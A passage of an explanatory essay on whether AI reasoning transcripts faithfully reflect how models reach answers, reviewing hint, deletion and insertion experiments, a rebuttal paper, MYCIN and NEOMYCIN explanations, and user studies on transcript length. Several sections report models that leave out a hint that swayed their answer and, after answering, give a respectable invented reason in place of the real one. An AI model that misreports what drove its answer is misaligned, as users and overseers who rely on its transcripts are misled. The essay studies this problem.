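If the model switches, the hint probably made the difference, especially if the switch recurs when the researchers repeat the question. In that case, a transcript that does not mention the hint leaves out a cause of the answer. The test does not show whether the rest of the transcript is accurate, and Barez and colleagues point out that mentioning the hint does not prove that the other steps mattered.

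Turpin and colleagues tested a hidden cue of this kind on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in 2023. They put the correct option in the same position in every multiple-choice example in the prompt, and the models then often picked that position even when it was wrong. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by as much as 36% and that the explanations never mentioned the position.

In Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models trained to reason a prompt containing a hint at the answer, then checked whether their reasoning acknowledged the hint. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. They also write that the models "almost never" acknowledged the hint's influence, which is too strong given those rates. Both models are now old, and the study is best read as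 the result that made this problem well known.

These percentages depend heavily on the hints and the scoring, so no single figure describes how faithful DeepSeek-R1's transcripts are. In a separate study by Chua and Evans, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which did not have the same reasoning training. Training a model to reason may therefore make its transcripts more complete.

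In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) reports a December 2025 test of whether eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, would mention hints that pointed to a wrong answer. Some hints were tags that marked the wrong option as verified, and others stated that a user who was usually right believed it was correct. Under an ordinary instruction to think step by step, the models mentioned the hint in 394 of 1,908 trials, or 20.7%. The rate was 2.0% for GPT-5.2 and 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Mehta then asked the models whether they had noticed any hints, they answered yes in 99.4% of trials.

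Mehta's conclusion that the models saw the hints and chose not to report them is stronger than the figures support, because the 20.7% covers all trials, including those in which the model did not follow the hint. In one example, the question is what GDP stands for, and a tag marks a wrong option as verified. The model gives the right answer without mentioning the tag, and its reasoning may be an accurate record of how it reached that answer.

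In the worrying trials, the model picked the hinted wrong answer and did not mention the hint. Mehta's tables contain 382 (10%) of these among the 3,819 trials without an explicit instruction to report hints. Some of the 382 may be ordinary mistakes that happened to match the hint.

The follow-up answers are also weak evidence. In a control experiment, Mehta told models to check for hints in questions that contained none, and the models reported hints in 150 of 220 trials (68.2%). Asking about hints can evidently be enough to make a model report one. Mehta also lists 317 of the 382 silent trials as denials at follow-up, but the overall rates allow for only about 33. The two figures may refer to different parts of the follow-up question, which asked both whether the model had noticed a hint and whether the hint had influenced it.

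Mehta detected mentions by searching the responses for keywords, including "notice" and "note that", and did not check the results by hand. For models whose developers withhold the raw transcript, the figures may therefore reflect the working in the visible response, not the hidden transcript. The study still gives reason for caution about one obvious remedy, telling models to report any hints. In one experiment, this instruction reduced their accuracy from 43.6% to 27.7% and raised the rate at which they followed the hints from 29.5% to 53.2%.

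### Deleting and altering steps

Another test is to alter the transcript before the model answers. If the answer depends on a step, removing or falsifying that step should often change the answer. Barez and colleagues cite an example from Lanham and colleagues in which the experimenters deleted "144 = 12 × 12" from a transcript about the square root of 144, and the model still answered 12.

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in medicine, MYCIN's field. They gave 14 models multiple-choice questions from four medical benchmarks. Then they cut the models' reasoning transcripts short, deleted or reordered steps, replaced decisive words or inserted neutral sentences, and had the models continue from the altered text. The median change in accuracy was about zero, and for 11 of the 14 models it was within 1.6 percentage points. Nine of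 the models also answered without step-by-step reasoning, and the median difference in accuracy was 0.4 points in favour of answering directly.

Xu and colleagues also edited the questions to see whether the transcripts would reflect the new facts. They reversed negations, swapped "mild" and "severe", and changed patients' ages or sex. In a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, they changed "acute" to "chronic". Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about the acute condition and gave the same answer, acetazolamide.

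In 72.9% of such edits, the transcript did not mention the change and the answer stayed the same. Keeping the answer was usually reasonable, since two clinicians found no clear change in the correct answer for 98.5% of a sample of 197 edited questions. The problem is that the transcripts mentioned the new fact in only 10.5% of cases. A transcript could take account of a fact without naming it, but a second scoring method that judged meaning instead of matching words found the same pattern at almost the same rate, 74.3%.

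Xu and colleagues call these transcripts "decorative", meaning that they do not drive the answer. They add that this is a weaker criticism than calling them unfaithful, which would also require the transcripts to misdescribe what drove the answer.

Even the weaker charge needs some caution. If an answer stays the same after researchers damage the transcript, the transcript may never have affected it, or the model may have reached it another way. The model still had the question, so it could have solved the problem again. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that language models have such backup routes. Average accuracy can also stay level while some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

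A changed answer is ambiguous too, because the edited transcript may be so unlike anything the model would write that its oddness disrupts the answer. A transcript can also help regardless of its content. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which some models solved more problems after producing meaningless filler such as dots, apparently because each extra token allows more calculation.

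The choice of models and questions limits the result further. Eleven of the 14 models were open models with at most 14 billion parameters. The other three were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, for which the researchers had stored no transcripts, so the 72.9% does not cover them. When models do just as well without writing anything, a transcript contributes little to the answer. On a problem too hard to solve in one pass, the answer should depend much more on the written steps. Barez and colleagues accept this point and suggest judging transcripts task by task.

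### Inserting foreign reasoning

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, added reasoning instead of removing it. They wrote 50 requests for lists in which the model almost always included a particular item, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Then they placed a sentence at the start of the transcript, as if the model had written it, giving a reason to leave that item out. The extreme reason for avoiding Einstein was that he was human and the model hated humans. The plausible reason was that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name.

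The researchers ran each request 100 times per model in each condition, for a total of 45,000 runs. After the runs with an insertion, they asked the model why it had not mentioned the item. A second language model judged whether the reply presented the inserted reason as the first model's own.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists that include the item, no insertion | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
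| Lists that include it, extreme reason | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Lists that include it, plausible reason | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Replies that give the extreme reason | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Replies that give the plausible reason | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

The first three rows show that text in a transcript can strongly affect the answer. This counts against the view that transcripts only comment on a decision already made. However, an order to avoid Einstein is more direct than most of what a model writes in its own transcripts.

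The last two rows concern explanations the models gave after answering. The models typically left out the inserted reason and gave a respectable one instead, such as wanting to cover a variety of scientific fields. In these runs, the later explanation was unreliable, but the raw transcript plainly stated the real reason Einstein was missing.

The disclosure rates for DeepSeek-R1 may be somewhat too low. The researchers describe asking the follow-up question in all 30,000 runs with an insertion, but in up to 44% of DeepSeek-R1's runs the item was on the list, so there was no omission to explain. This hardly affects the two Qwen models, which usually left the item out. Qwen3-235B also gave the plausible reason in most cases, so models often fail to disclose, but not always.

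A newer study, *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), injects a false belief about the user's request into the model and compares the request the model reports receiving with what it then writes.

### Does an omission make a transcript unfaithful?

Researchers disagree about what these experiments show. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) challenged an early version of the paper by Barez and colleagues, who reply briefly in the November 2026 version.

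Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the answer. A hint that changes the answer is clearly an important factor, though the explanation need not include every detail of the calculation. Their criteria also include sound reasoning, which they acknowledge is not a strict criterion. It fits a record poorly, because an accurate record of a bad inference is itself unsound.

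Besides the hint studies, Barez and colleagues rely on research that looks inside the network. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model combined features that did the addition with something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to one near 60. When asked how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues think such mismatches will persist because a network computes many things in parallel, while a transcript is a single sequence of text and can describe at most one route.

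They also surveyed 1,000 recent papers on reasoning transcripts and found that 21.7% relied on transcripts as an account of the model's computation, either in their methods or in a safety argument. Among the papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did so.

Zaman and Srivastava reply that any short account of a complicated process has to leave things out, so a missing hint may mean that the transcript is incomplete rather than false. They first repeated the hint test on three small models and found the usual high failure rate, with at least 80% of transcripts failing. Then they re-examined the failures in other ways.

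In one test, replacing the transcript with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of the failed cases in many settings, and in 60% in one setting. Those transcripts had therefore affected the answer even though they did not mention the hint.

Next they sampled many transcripts for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* would mention the hint. If *n* runs followed the hint and *m* of them mentioned it, this is

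$$1-\binom{n-m}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

One model scored almost 0.9 with 16 samples when the hint was attributed to a Stanford professor. Zaman and Srivastava take this as a sign that the model can report the hint but often leaves it out for brevity. However, the measure rises with *k* whenever any run mentions the hint. If 2 of 10 runs mention it, the score for *k* = 4 is 1 − 70/210, or about 0.67. A user normally sees only one transcript, and a high score does not mean that transcript is likely to mention the hint.

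Zaman and Srivastava recognise that the measure could just be picking out runs that happened to mention the hint. They argue against this by pointing out that the small models' scores barely rose when the hint was a data tag or a pattern of black squares. But the scores would also barely rise if the models had a very low chance of mentioning those hints.

Their strongest evidence comes from swapping transcripts. Let *x* be the question and *c* the transcript written for it, and let *x*ₕ and *c*ₕ be the question with the hint and the transcript written for that. If *p* is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer, then, averaging over questions,

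$$\text{direct effect}=\mathbb{E}\,[\,p(x_h,c)-p(x,c)\,]$$

$$\text{indirect effect}=\mathbb{E}\,[\,p(x,c_h)-p(x,c)\,].$$

The direct effect is the effect of adding the hint while keeping the original transcript. The indirect effect is the effect of leaving the hint out but giving the model a transcript written under the hint's influence. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the transcripts did not mention the hint. With the data tag, the direct effect was generally larger, which is consistent with the model taking the answer from the tag and writing a justification for it.

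So a transcript that does not name the hint can still be part of how the hint affects the answer. This is good evidence against dismissing all such transcripts as empty, but much weaker evidence that they explain the answer. Suppose a professor's opinion leads a model to write a chemical argument for B, and the argument then makes B more likely. The argument helped produce the answer, but a reader would think the chemistry had decided it and would not know about the professor.

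The hint test has a measurement problem too. Zaman and Srivastava used a language model to decide whether a transcript mentioned the hint, but the model identified only 31% of the mentions that human labelers found. Their failure rate of at least 80% is therefore probably too high. They got the same finding when they repeated the three-dots test on transcripts that contained no words from the hint.

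The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all transcripts are faithful, and Barez and colleagues want people to go on using transcripts for communication and monitoring. Both want further tests alongside the transcript. They differ on how much a transcript may omit. An incomplete transcript can still be valuable evidence for a researcher studying a model, but leaving out a factor that changed the answer is a serious omission for someone deciding whether to trust that answer, whether the transcript is called incomplete or unfaithful.

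### A defect that rule traces did not have

MYCIN's traces were also incomplete, but they had the same gaps in every consultation, and the developers could list them. Apart from those gaps, MYCIN passed the record check by design, because it translated its explanations from the rules it ran.

A reasoning transcript has no such guarantee. It can shape the answer, as the insertion experiment shows, but it can also omit the factor that decided it. What it omits varies with the model, the type of hint and even the run, so a reader can't know what to correct for. Clancey complained that an accurate record explained too little. A transcript may be inaccurate, so its unfaithfulness is a new defect rather than a repetition of the one he described.

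Users can run a rough version of the hint test even when a product shows only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it. If they suspect that their own opinion swayed an answer, they can remove the opinion from the question and ask again in a new conversation, preferably several times. If the new answers consistently differ from the original, the opinion probably mattered, whatever the displayed reasoning contains. The test works only for influences that users think to remove.

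## Check whether readers can see the strategy behind the steps

MYCIN's rule traces left out the program's strategy, the plan behind its steps. Reasoning transcripts look better because they often contain sentences such as "Let me first find the total". Such a sentence explains the strategy only if the model then follows the plan and the reader notices it. NEOMYCIN, which Clancey built to fix this fault in MYCIN, is a useful comparison because its explanations could include the plan it was following.

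### How NEOMYCIN stated its plan

The plan came from Tim Beckett, a physician known at Stanford for good teaching. Clancey and his colleague Reed Letsinger taped interviews and classes with him in 1980. When a student asked a mock patient whether gargling made a sore throat better or worse, Beckett suggested starting with a couple of general questions "rather than zeroing in". The advice isn't specific to any disease, so a student can use it with any patient.

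In *NEOMYCIN* (1981), Clancey and Letsinger proposed storing a general plan of this kind separately from the medical facts. By 1983, when Hasling, Clancey and Rennels published *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System*, the plan consisted of 30 tasks, such as testing a hypothesis, and 74 metarules, which are if-then rules for carrying out the tasks. None of the metarules mentioned medicine. To apply one, the program looked up the relevant medical facts in a separate store.

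In one consultation, the patient is Mary, aged 42, who has a headache, a stiff neck and nausea. The program asks how severe the headache is, and the user types WHY. The reply depends on a metarule that tells the program to ask about any feature that characterises the finding it is considering. The program produces the reply as follows:

1. It has kept a record of each task it started, the metarule that started it, and what the task was about. Here the task is about the headache.
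2. It looks up the task and the metarule that led to the question.
3. It prints the purpose of the task, which is to characterise the new information and develop the list of possible diagnoses.
4. It prints the metarule's condition with the details of the case filled in: severity is a characterising feature of headache.

If the user types ABSTRACT, the program prints the same condition without the details. If the user types WHY again, it prints a broader purpose, such as thoroughly considering any new finding.

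Hasling and her colleagues print a MYCIN rule trace for comparison. The two programs are asking different questions, but the contrast between their replies is clear even when the replies are shortened.

| | MYCIN | NEOMYCIN |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does Mary live in a crowded environment? | Has Mary been hospitalized recently? |
| Reply to WHY | This will help to determine which organisms might be causing the infection. It is meningitis, it is bacterial, and the stain showed no organisms. If Mary lives in a crowded environment, there is weak evidence (0.2) for *Neisseria meningitidis*. | We are trying to round out the diagnostic information by looking generally into her medical history. There are general questions we have not asked that could help. |
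| What a student could use elsewhere | A link between crowding and one organism | A reason to check the general history before finishing |

In the MYCIN reply, only the order of the conditions suggests a plan. If a NEOMYCIN user types HOW after the question about hospitals, the program lists the stages of its plan: forming a general idea of the problem, refining the diagnosis with specific questions, and filling in the background, which is the current stage.

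NEOMYCIN also uses the same task in different situations. It asks about fever to decide whether Mary has an infection, and later about a biopsy to decide whether she has tuberculosis. A student who reads both replies can see that the program is testing a hypothesis each time.

These explanations were accurate because the metarules controlled every question and inference, so the program printed the plan it followed. Hasling and colleagues found that any control left in ordinary program functions produced steps they could not explain properly, so they rewrote two of these functions as tasks.

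NEOMYCIN's explanations did not always read well. When the user asked how the program was deciding about tuberculosis, four of the eight lines it printed were about giving thorough consideration to recent findings. Clancey later reported that the program skipped a task unless the task changed the program's focus, such as from a list of hypotheses to a single one. Although NEOMYCIN could state its strategy, it could not explain why its metarules came in a particular order.

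NEOMYCIN is good evidence that a program can state its plan, but there is little evidence about how much this helped readers. Hasling and colleagues mention trials in which people had to understand the medical concepts before they could appreciate an explanation of strategy, but they give no numbers.

### Do planning sentences steer a language model?

A language model can write "Let me check this another way" and then not do so, because no metarule connects the sentence to what follows. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, tested how much different kinds of sentence affect the answer. They used DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B, a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, and chose ten hard maths problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect transcript for each problem, and the 20 transcripts averaged 144 sentences.

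One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model's initial approach would give 5 × 4 = 20. The right answer is 19, because 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero does not count. Suppose the model then writes, "Let me convert it to decimal and check", and the arithmetic that follows gives 19. It isn't obvious whether the planning sentence or the arithmetic led to the correct answer.

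Bogdan and colleagues first tried a method from earlier research. They stopped the model after each sentence, made it answer immediately, and repeated this 100 times to see how much each sentence shifted the answers. By this measure, calculations were the most important kind of sentence. But the method underrates plans. A model that has to answer right after writing a plan to convert to decimal has not done the conversion yet, so it will probably still answer 20.

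Their main method lets the model finish. For a sentence *S*, they generated 100 continuations that kept *S* and 100 in which the model wrote a new sentence *T* at that point. They then compared the final answers, counting only the cases in which *T* differed in meaning from *S*:

$$\text{importance}(S)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\,\big\|\,p(A)\,\big]$$

Here *p*(*A*) is the distribution of final answers with the sentence, and *p*(*A*′) is the distribution without it. *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two distributions differ and is zero when they are the same. In an invented example, 80% of continuations with the planning sentence end in 19 and 20% in 20, while 30% of those without it end in 19 and 70% in 20. The importance is then 0.3 ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58.

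By this measure, sentences that set out a plan or express doubt, including those that backtrack from an earlier step ("Wait..."), mattered more than calculations or recalled facts. This is probably because once the model has settled on a plan, it will usually do the calculation the plan requires.

Measurements inside the network support the same conclusion, though less strongly. Attention heads are components of the network that determine how much each earlier token affects the next one. Some heads concentrate on a few earlier sentences, which were mostly planning, doubting and checking sentences. The correlation between the attention a sentence received from these heads and its measured effect on later sentences was only 0.22.

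This is reasonable evidence that planning sentences can steer a transcript. But the choice of problems probably made the effect larger, because a change of plan can matter most when the model is undecided between a right and a wrong answer. Xu and colleagues found little effect from damaging transcripts in their medical experiments, but they mostly used models that did about as well without writing any reasoning. The main results of *Thought Anchors* also come from one fairly small model and one subject.

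Later work broadly supports the finding. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) used the attention method and found that many influential sentences were planning or self-reflection and added no facts or calculations. The paper is about stopping competitors from training their own models on a company's transcripts. It suggests altering these sentences, which could spoil the transcript as training material while leaving most of its content and the final answer intact. A company that did this to its published transcripts would be changing the sentences that readers most need in order to see the strategy.

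In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) extended the method by resampling repeatedly to measure how persistently a sentence's content returns after they remove it. They treat the text up to any sentence as the start of many possible continuations. A user sees only one of these, and the model may follow a different plan on another run.

Users can't easily run this kind of test. According to *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?*, finding the important sentences takes hundreds of runs per prompt. The same paper reports that small classifiers trained on the network's internal activity can predict which sentences matter. A company with access to that activity could use the predictions to highlight those sentences in a transcript, which readers otherwise have to find by reading.

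### Can readers find the sentences that matter?

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which earlier sentence in a transcript led to a later one. They used two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, and built the test as follows:

1. Both models solved 15 school-level maths problems, which produced 30 transcripts. The researchers split these into sentences.
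2. They chose a target sentence, deleted one earlier sentence, and had the model write the target again with everything else unchanged.
3. Another language model scored how similar the old and new versions were. A score of 2 or less out of 10 meant that the deletion had changed the target, and a score of 8 or more meant that it had not. The researchers set aside the cases in between.
4. Each question showed the transcript up to the target and marked four earlier sentences. Deleting one of them changed the target, and deleting any of the other three did not. Participants had to pick the one that did, and they saw the beginning of the replacement sentence as a hint.

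The 80 participants all had a degree and spoke English as their first language. Each answered the same 50 questions, with bonuses for high scorers, and typically spent 44 seconds on a question. They averaged 29.0% correct, when guessing would give 25%, and individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. A background in science or technology made no significant difference to scores, and neither did using AI more often or spending longer on a question.

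Agreement among participants was not a reliable sign of a correct answer either. At least half the participants chose the same answer on 25 of the questions. Levy and colleagues report in the abstract that these majority answers were right 42% of the time, but give 40% in the introduction and the results. The correct figure for these questions must be 40%, or 10 out of 25, because no whole number out of 25 gives 42%.

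The average combines very different scores for the two models. Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's transcripts, well above the 25% or so expected from guessing, and 20.9% on Qwen3-32B's, which is below it. The low score for Qwen3-32B suggests that its transcripts drew readers towards the wrong sentences.

### What deleting a sentence measures

One question concerns James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. Participants had to explain the target sentence, "Each sprint is 60 meters." The four options, with A shortened and B paraphrased, were:

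- A: "Okay, let's see."
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the 60-metre length of each sprint
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: "First, let's understand the components here."

The correct answer is C, though many people would choose B because it contains the fact that the target repeats. Without C, the model began its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find" instead of stating the length of a sprint. Deleting B did not change the target, presumably because the original question also gives the length.

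C is a good answer in one sense, because it is a planning sentence and removing it changed what the model did next, which fits the results of *Thought Anchors*. A reader could easily dismiss it as filler. But the test did not check whether removing C changed the final answer of 540 metres, and there is no obvious reason why it should. B also better explains why the target is true, so someone who chose B may have understood the reasoning and failed only to predict the model's next sentence.

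Other questions come closer to testing wording alone. In a problem about a dance class, the target is "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4", and after the deletion the model began to work out 25% of 16 as a decimal. Both versions calculate the same quantity, but the test counts them as different. In a problem about buying glasses, the target is "Wait, is that right?", which comes after 17 other sentences. When the first of these, "Okay, let's see", was deleted, the model went straight to stating the total. It is hard to see how anyone could have worked this out from the text.

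The deletion method may also exaggerate small influences. Levy and colleagues set the models to choose the most probable token every time, so that nothing except the deletion could change the target. But if two continuations are almost equally probable, a trivial edit can change which one the model chooses. A single rerun can't distinguish this from a large effect, whereas the 100 continuations in *Thought Anchors* can.

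Deletion tests can also miss real influences. If a transcript states the same fact twice, deleting either copy may change nothing, even though the model would be stuck if both were deleted. In one problem, most participants chose the sentence stating that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. The target sentence requires this fact, but the test counted their answer as wrong because the transcript repeats the fact just before the target.

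Levy and colleagues could fairly reply that they set out to measure how the model uses its text, and that a model's dependence on "Okay, let's see" is part of that. Their results are good evidence that readers cannot predict the effect of individual sentences, but much weaker evidence that readers cannot follow the argument or recognise the overall plan, because the study did not test either. The problems were also so easy that the models got them all right, so the choice of strategy could make little difference.

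### Does putting the plan first help?

If readers struggle to find the plan in a transcript, an obvious remedy is to state it at the top. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared this format with five others. They had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, logic and factual research problems in all six formats, and kept 27 problems that it answered correctly in every format. To test how well readers found mistakes, they inserted a single error into some of the texts.

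The 50 participants, recruited through university classes, each worked on three problems and saw all six formats for each. They looked for important steps in one problem, looked for errors in another, and rated how much they would rely on the reasoning in the third. At the end they chose the format they found most helpful overall, though five saw no difference.

| Format | What it contains | Votes for most helpful | Located the error | False alarms |
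|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | An answer, with no request for steps | 3 | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) |
| Plain steps | Ordinary step-by-step working | 11 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) |
| Repeated attempts | Five sets of steps and a majority answer | 0 | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) |
| Plan first | A plan, then the working that follows it | 13 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) |
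| Subproblems | Smaller questions, answered in order | 11 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) |
| Template | A general method, then its use on the problem | 7 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) |

The plan-first format got the most votes, though only two more than plain steps. Participants also chose it most often as best at showing how steps related to each other. But they were much worse at locating errors in it. Among those who identified a particular step as the error in a flawed text, 57.1% were right with the plan-first format, compared with 95.5% with plain steps.

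They noticed that something was wrong about equally often in both formats, flagging 23 of the 24 flawed plan-first texts they saw and 22 of the 24 with plain steps. But they had trouble locating the mistake in plan-first texts, possibly because these texts cover the same material twice, so a mistake in one part can look like a mistake in the other.

The gap of nine misses to one is too large to be due to chance alone, but it comes from very few texts. Lim and colleagues inserted errors into only six problems for each of these two formats, so one or two errors that were unusually hard to recognise could account for much of the difference. The errors in the plan-first texts may have been harder for reasons unrelated to the format. None of the 12 people who located the error in a plan-first text chose the researchers' label for it, such as "incorrect calculation", whereas 10 of 21 did so with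 plain steps.

The false alarms are even weaker evidence, because the difference between 19.2% and 7.7% is only three responses. A false alarm here means that a participant flagged a correct text or answered that they could not tell.

The questions about important steps bear most directly on strategy. Lim and colleagues asked participants which step showed a change of approach, and 60% of responses named one for the plan-first format, compared with 58% for plain steps and 64% for the template format. These percentages include every response that named a step, whether or not the choice was sensible. Participants also had to pick the step that led most directly to the answer, and putting the plan first did not help them agree. Their agreement was 0.26 for plan-first texts and 0.30 for plain steps, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

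These texts were all very short, averaging 3.79 steps, whereas the transcripts in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences. Readers need little help to follow four steps, so a plan may just give them more to read. A plan could be far more useful in a long transcript, where readers can lose track of the strategy. GPT-5 is also a reasoning model, so it probably did much of its reasoning out of sight before it wrote the text that participants saw. The study is therefore better evidence about how to lay out a short worked solution than about raw transcripts.

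### A plan that readers may not recognise

Reasoning transcripts show the strategy behind the steps better than rule traces do, but readers may still miss it. The transcripts often include a plan, and on difficult maths problems the planning sentences help determine the answer. But the plan is mixed with calculations, repeated facts and abandoned attempts, whereas NEOMYCIN gave its plan separately, in reply to a question.

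A summary might show readers the model's strategy better than the raw transcript does. The summary in the earlier pen example, "Worked out the price per pen in each pack and compared the two", states the strategy clearly. None of these studies tested whether people can describe a model's plan after reading a long transcript or a summary of one. Readers can check by trying to put the plan into a sentence that would also fit a different problem, as Beckett did for his students. If they can't, the transcript has not explained the model's strategy to them, even if many of its sentences begin "Let me first".

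## Measure what length does to the reader

MYCIN's developers complained that rule traces were long and cluttered, but they did not measure how the length affected readers. Reasoning transcripts can be far longer. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 that averages over 15,000 tokens on maths questions. That is around 10,000 words, or more than 40 minutes of reading for most people.

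People often call long transcripts overwhelming, a word that covers several problems. Readers may find the text tiring, fail to understand it, do worse at the task they are using it for, or misjudge how well they have done. These problems do not always occur together. Someone can skim a transcript without strain and confidently choose the wrong answer, while someone else finds it exhausting and gets the answer right.

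### Four outcomes and how to measure them

| Outcome | Question | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Reported effort | How hard did the work feel? | Ratings on a questionnaire |
| Comprehension | Does the reader understand the model's reasoning? | The reader states the plan or finds a particular step, and researchers mark the reply |
| Task performance | Did the reader get the task right? | Score on problems with known answers |
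| Self-assessment | Does the reader know how well they did? | The reader's estimate or confidence, compared with the real score |

The usual questionnaire for effort is the NASA Task Load Index, in which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well they think they performed. Researchers often average the six ratings into one score from 0 to 100.

Self-assessment takes more care to measure. The simplest method is to ask people how many problems they think they solved and subtract the number they did solve. Researchers can also ask for a confidence rating *c* between 0 and 1 after each answer. If *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then over *n* answers

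$$\text{bias}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i-y_i),\qquad \text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i-y_i)^2 .$$

A positive bias means overconfidence, and a lower Brier score is better. Suppose someone gets six of ten problems right and reports 80% confidence every time. The bias is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and the Brier score is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.28. Reporting 50% every time would have given a better Brier score, 0.25.

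Neither number measures whether the person was more confident when right than when wrong. To measure that, researchers calculate the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The person in the example gave every answer the same rating and so scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

### Lower scores without a greater sense of effort

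Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, measured effort, performance and self-assessment in one experiment. They recruited 570 people in the United States to solve ten logical reasoning problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and excluded 11 from the analysis. In one problem, participants had to pick the statement that most resembles Voltaire's remark that common sense is not so common.

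Each participant saw the problem beside a chat window and had to send the assistant at least one message before answering. One group received only the model's answer. Another saw the raw transcript first and had to press a button to reveal the answer. The third saw a summary of the transcript with the answer. The researchers chose problems on which the models were right exactly half the time, so the model's score of 5 out of 10 doesn't measure its general ability.

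| | Answer only | Raw transcript | Transcript summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 187 | 183 | 189 |
| Model | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-20b | GPT-5 |
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Overestimation | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Brier score | 0.289 | 0.342 | 0.296 |
| Workload, 0–100 | 43.85 | 45.19 | 45.58 |
| Trust, 1–5 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
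| Average session, minutes | 43 | 51 | 59 |

The raw-transcript group solved 0.72 fewer problems than the answer-only group, although Fernandes and colleagues had predicted that seeing any reasoning would raise scores. The published averages and spreads give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.45 to 0.99 for that difference. The summary group solved 0.07 fewer problems than the answer-only group, with an interval from about 0.4 fewer to 0.2 more. The summary therefore probably lowered scores by less than half a problem in ten, and may not have lowered them at all.

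A participant who copied the model every time would have scored 5. The raw-transcript group scored 5.46, closer to 5 than the other groups, which would fit with following the model more often, including when it was wrong. In the paper's discussion, the researchers treat this group as level with the model, but their own test found 5.46 clearly higher than 5.

All three groups thought they had solved about eight problems. The raw-transcript group gave the same estimates as the answer-only group but scored lower, so it overestimated more. People who gave higher estimates did not reliably score higher in any group, with correlations of about 0.07 to 0.10. The confidence ratings were also poor. All three Brier scores were worse than the 0.25 that anyone could get by reporting 50% every time.

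Overall workload did not differ significantly between the groups, so measuring workload alone would have missed the drop in scores. Frustration fell from 38.2 with the answer only to 29.7 with the raw transcript and 28.8 with the summary, while physical demand rose from 27.0 to 33.6 and 39.4, and these changes partly cancel out in the overall average. The five ratings other than frustration average 45.0, 48.3 and 48.9, in the same order. Participants may therefore have felt that they worked a little harder but found the work less frustrating.

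In written comments, 19 of the 183 people who saw raw transcripts did describe them as a burden. One called the responses "so incredibly long", and another asked the assistant to "dumb it down". Many more, 65, mainly used the assistant as a source of answers, and 38 worked out their own answer and compared it with the model's.

Participants trusted the assistant more when it showed either kind of reasoning, and they also found it more interesting and exciting to use. Those who enjoyed it more also overestimated their scores more, and Fernandes and colleagues argue that the enjoyment caused the overestimation. But participants rated the assistant after finishing the problems, so believing they had done well may instead have led them to rate it more generously.

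### Was length the cause?

The experiment is good evidence that people can perform worse with a raw transcript without feeling more burdened. It is weaker evidence that length caused the drop, because the raw-transcript group differed from the others in two other ways.

It used a different model because OpenAI does not release GPT-5's raw transcripts. The researchers instead used gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model whose raw transcripts are available. They chose problems on which the two models scored the same, but one model's wrong arguments may still have been more persuasive or harder to follow. Participants could also ask unlimited follow-up questions, and the models may not have answered these equally well despite their equal scores on the ten problems.

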